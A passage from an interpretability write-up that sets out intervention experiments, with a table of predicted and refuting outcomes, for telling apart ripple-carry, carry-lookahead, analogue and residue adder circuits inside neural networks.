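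The procedure stops when an experiment supports a proposal, but Méloux and colleagues found support for many proposals at once in their networks. A better model would not remove this limitation. An agent looking for an adder should also have to name a rival circuit and run an experiment where the two would give different results.

### Results that would refute each design

Such experiments are possible because designed adders predict exact answers. For example, a researcher could take the label for a block of two columns from another sum. The supposed label should depend on whether the units carried if it is really a finished carry, but not if the network is a lookahead adder.

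A failed swap counts against a design only if the swap could have succeeded. Researchers should first check that swapping all the activations at the chosen place produces the source's whole answer, which shows that the necessary information passes through there. They should also look for copies of the signal, because a network that stores the same carry twice may give the same answer when only one copy is changed. In the residue design, the answer could stay the same because several overlapping remainders outweighed the one that changed, as could happen in Llama.

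The table assumes that researchers have made these checks. The residue example uses the moduli 3, 5 and 7.

| Design | Internal quantity | Intervention | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | A carry into each column, computed from the carry before it | In 57 + 48 = 105, change the finished carry into the tens from 1 to 0 | 95 | 195: the tens digit changes, but the carry into the hundreds does not |
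| Carry-lookahead | A label for a block of columns that does not depend on the columns below | In 1452 + 1541 = 2993, replace the label for the hundreds and tens together with the one from 1370 + 1650, then separately with the one from 1358 + 1645 | 3993 for the first swap and 2993 for the second | 3993 for both: the signal is a finished carry |
| Analogue sum | A weighted total of the lower columns, with a carry if it reaches 1 | Raise the total by 0.05 in 248 + 149 = 397, where it is 0.97, and in 241 + 132 = 373, where it is 0.73 | 497 for the first sum and still 373 for the second | Both sums need an equally large increase before the answer changes |
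| Residue | Separate remainders, each added without using the others | In 17 + 26 = 43, replace only the remainder on division by 7 with the one from 20 + 10 | 58 | The remainders on division by 3 or 5 change too |
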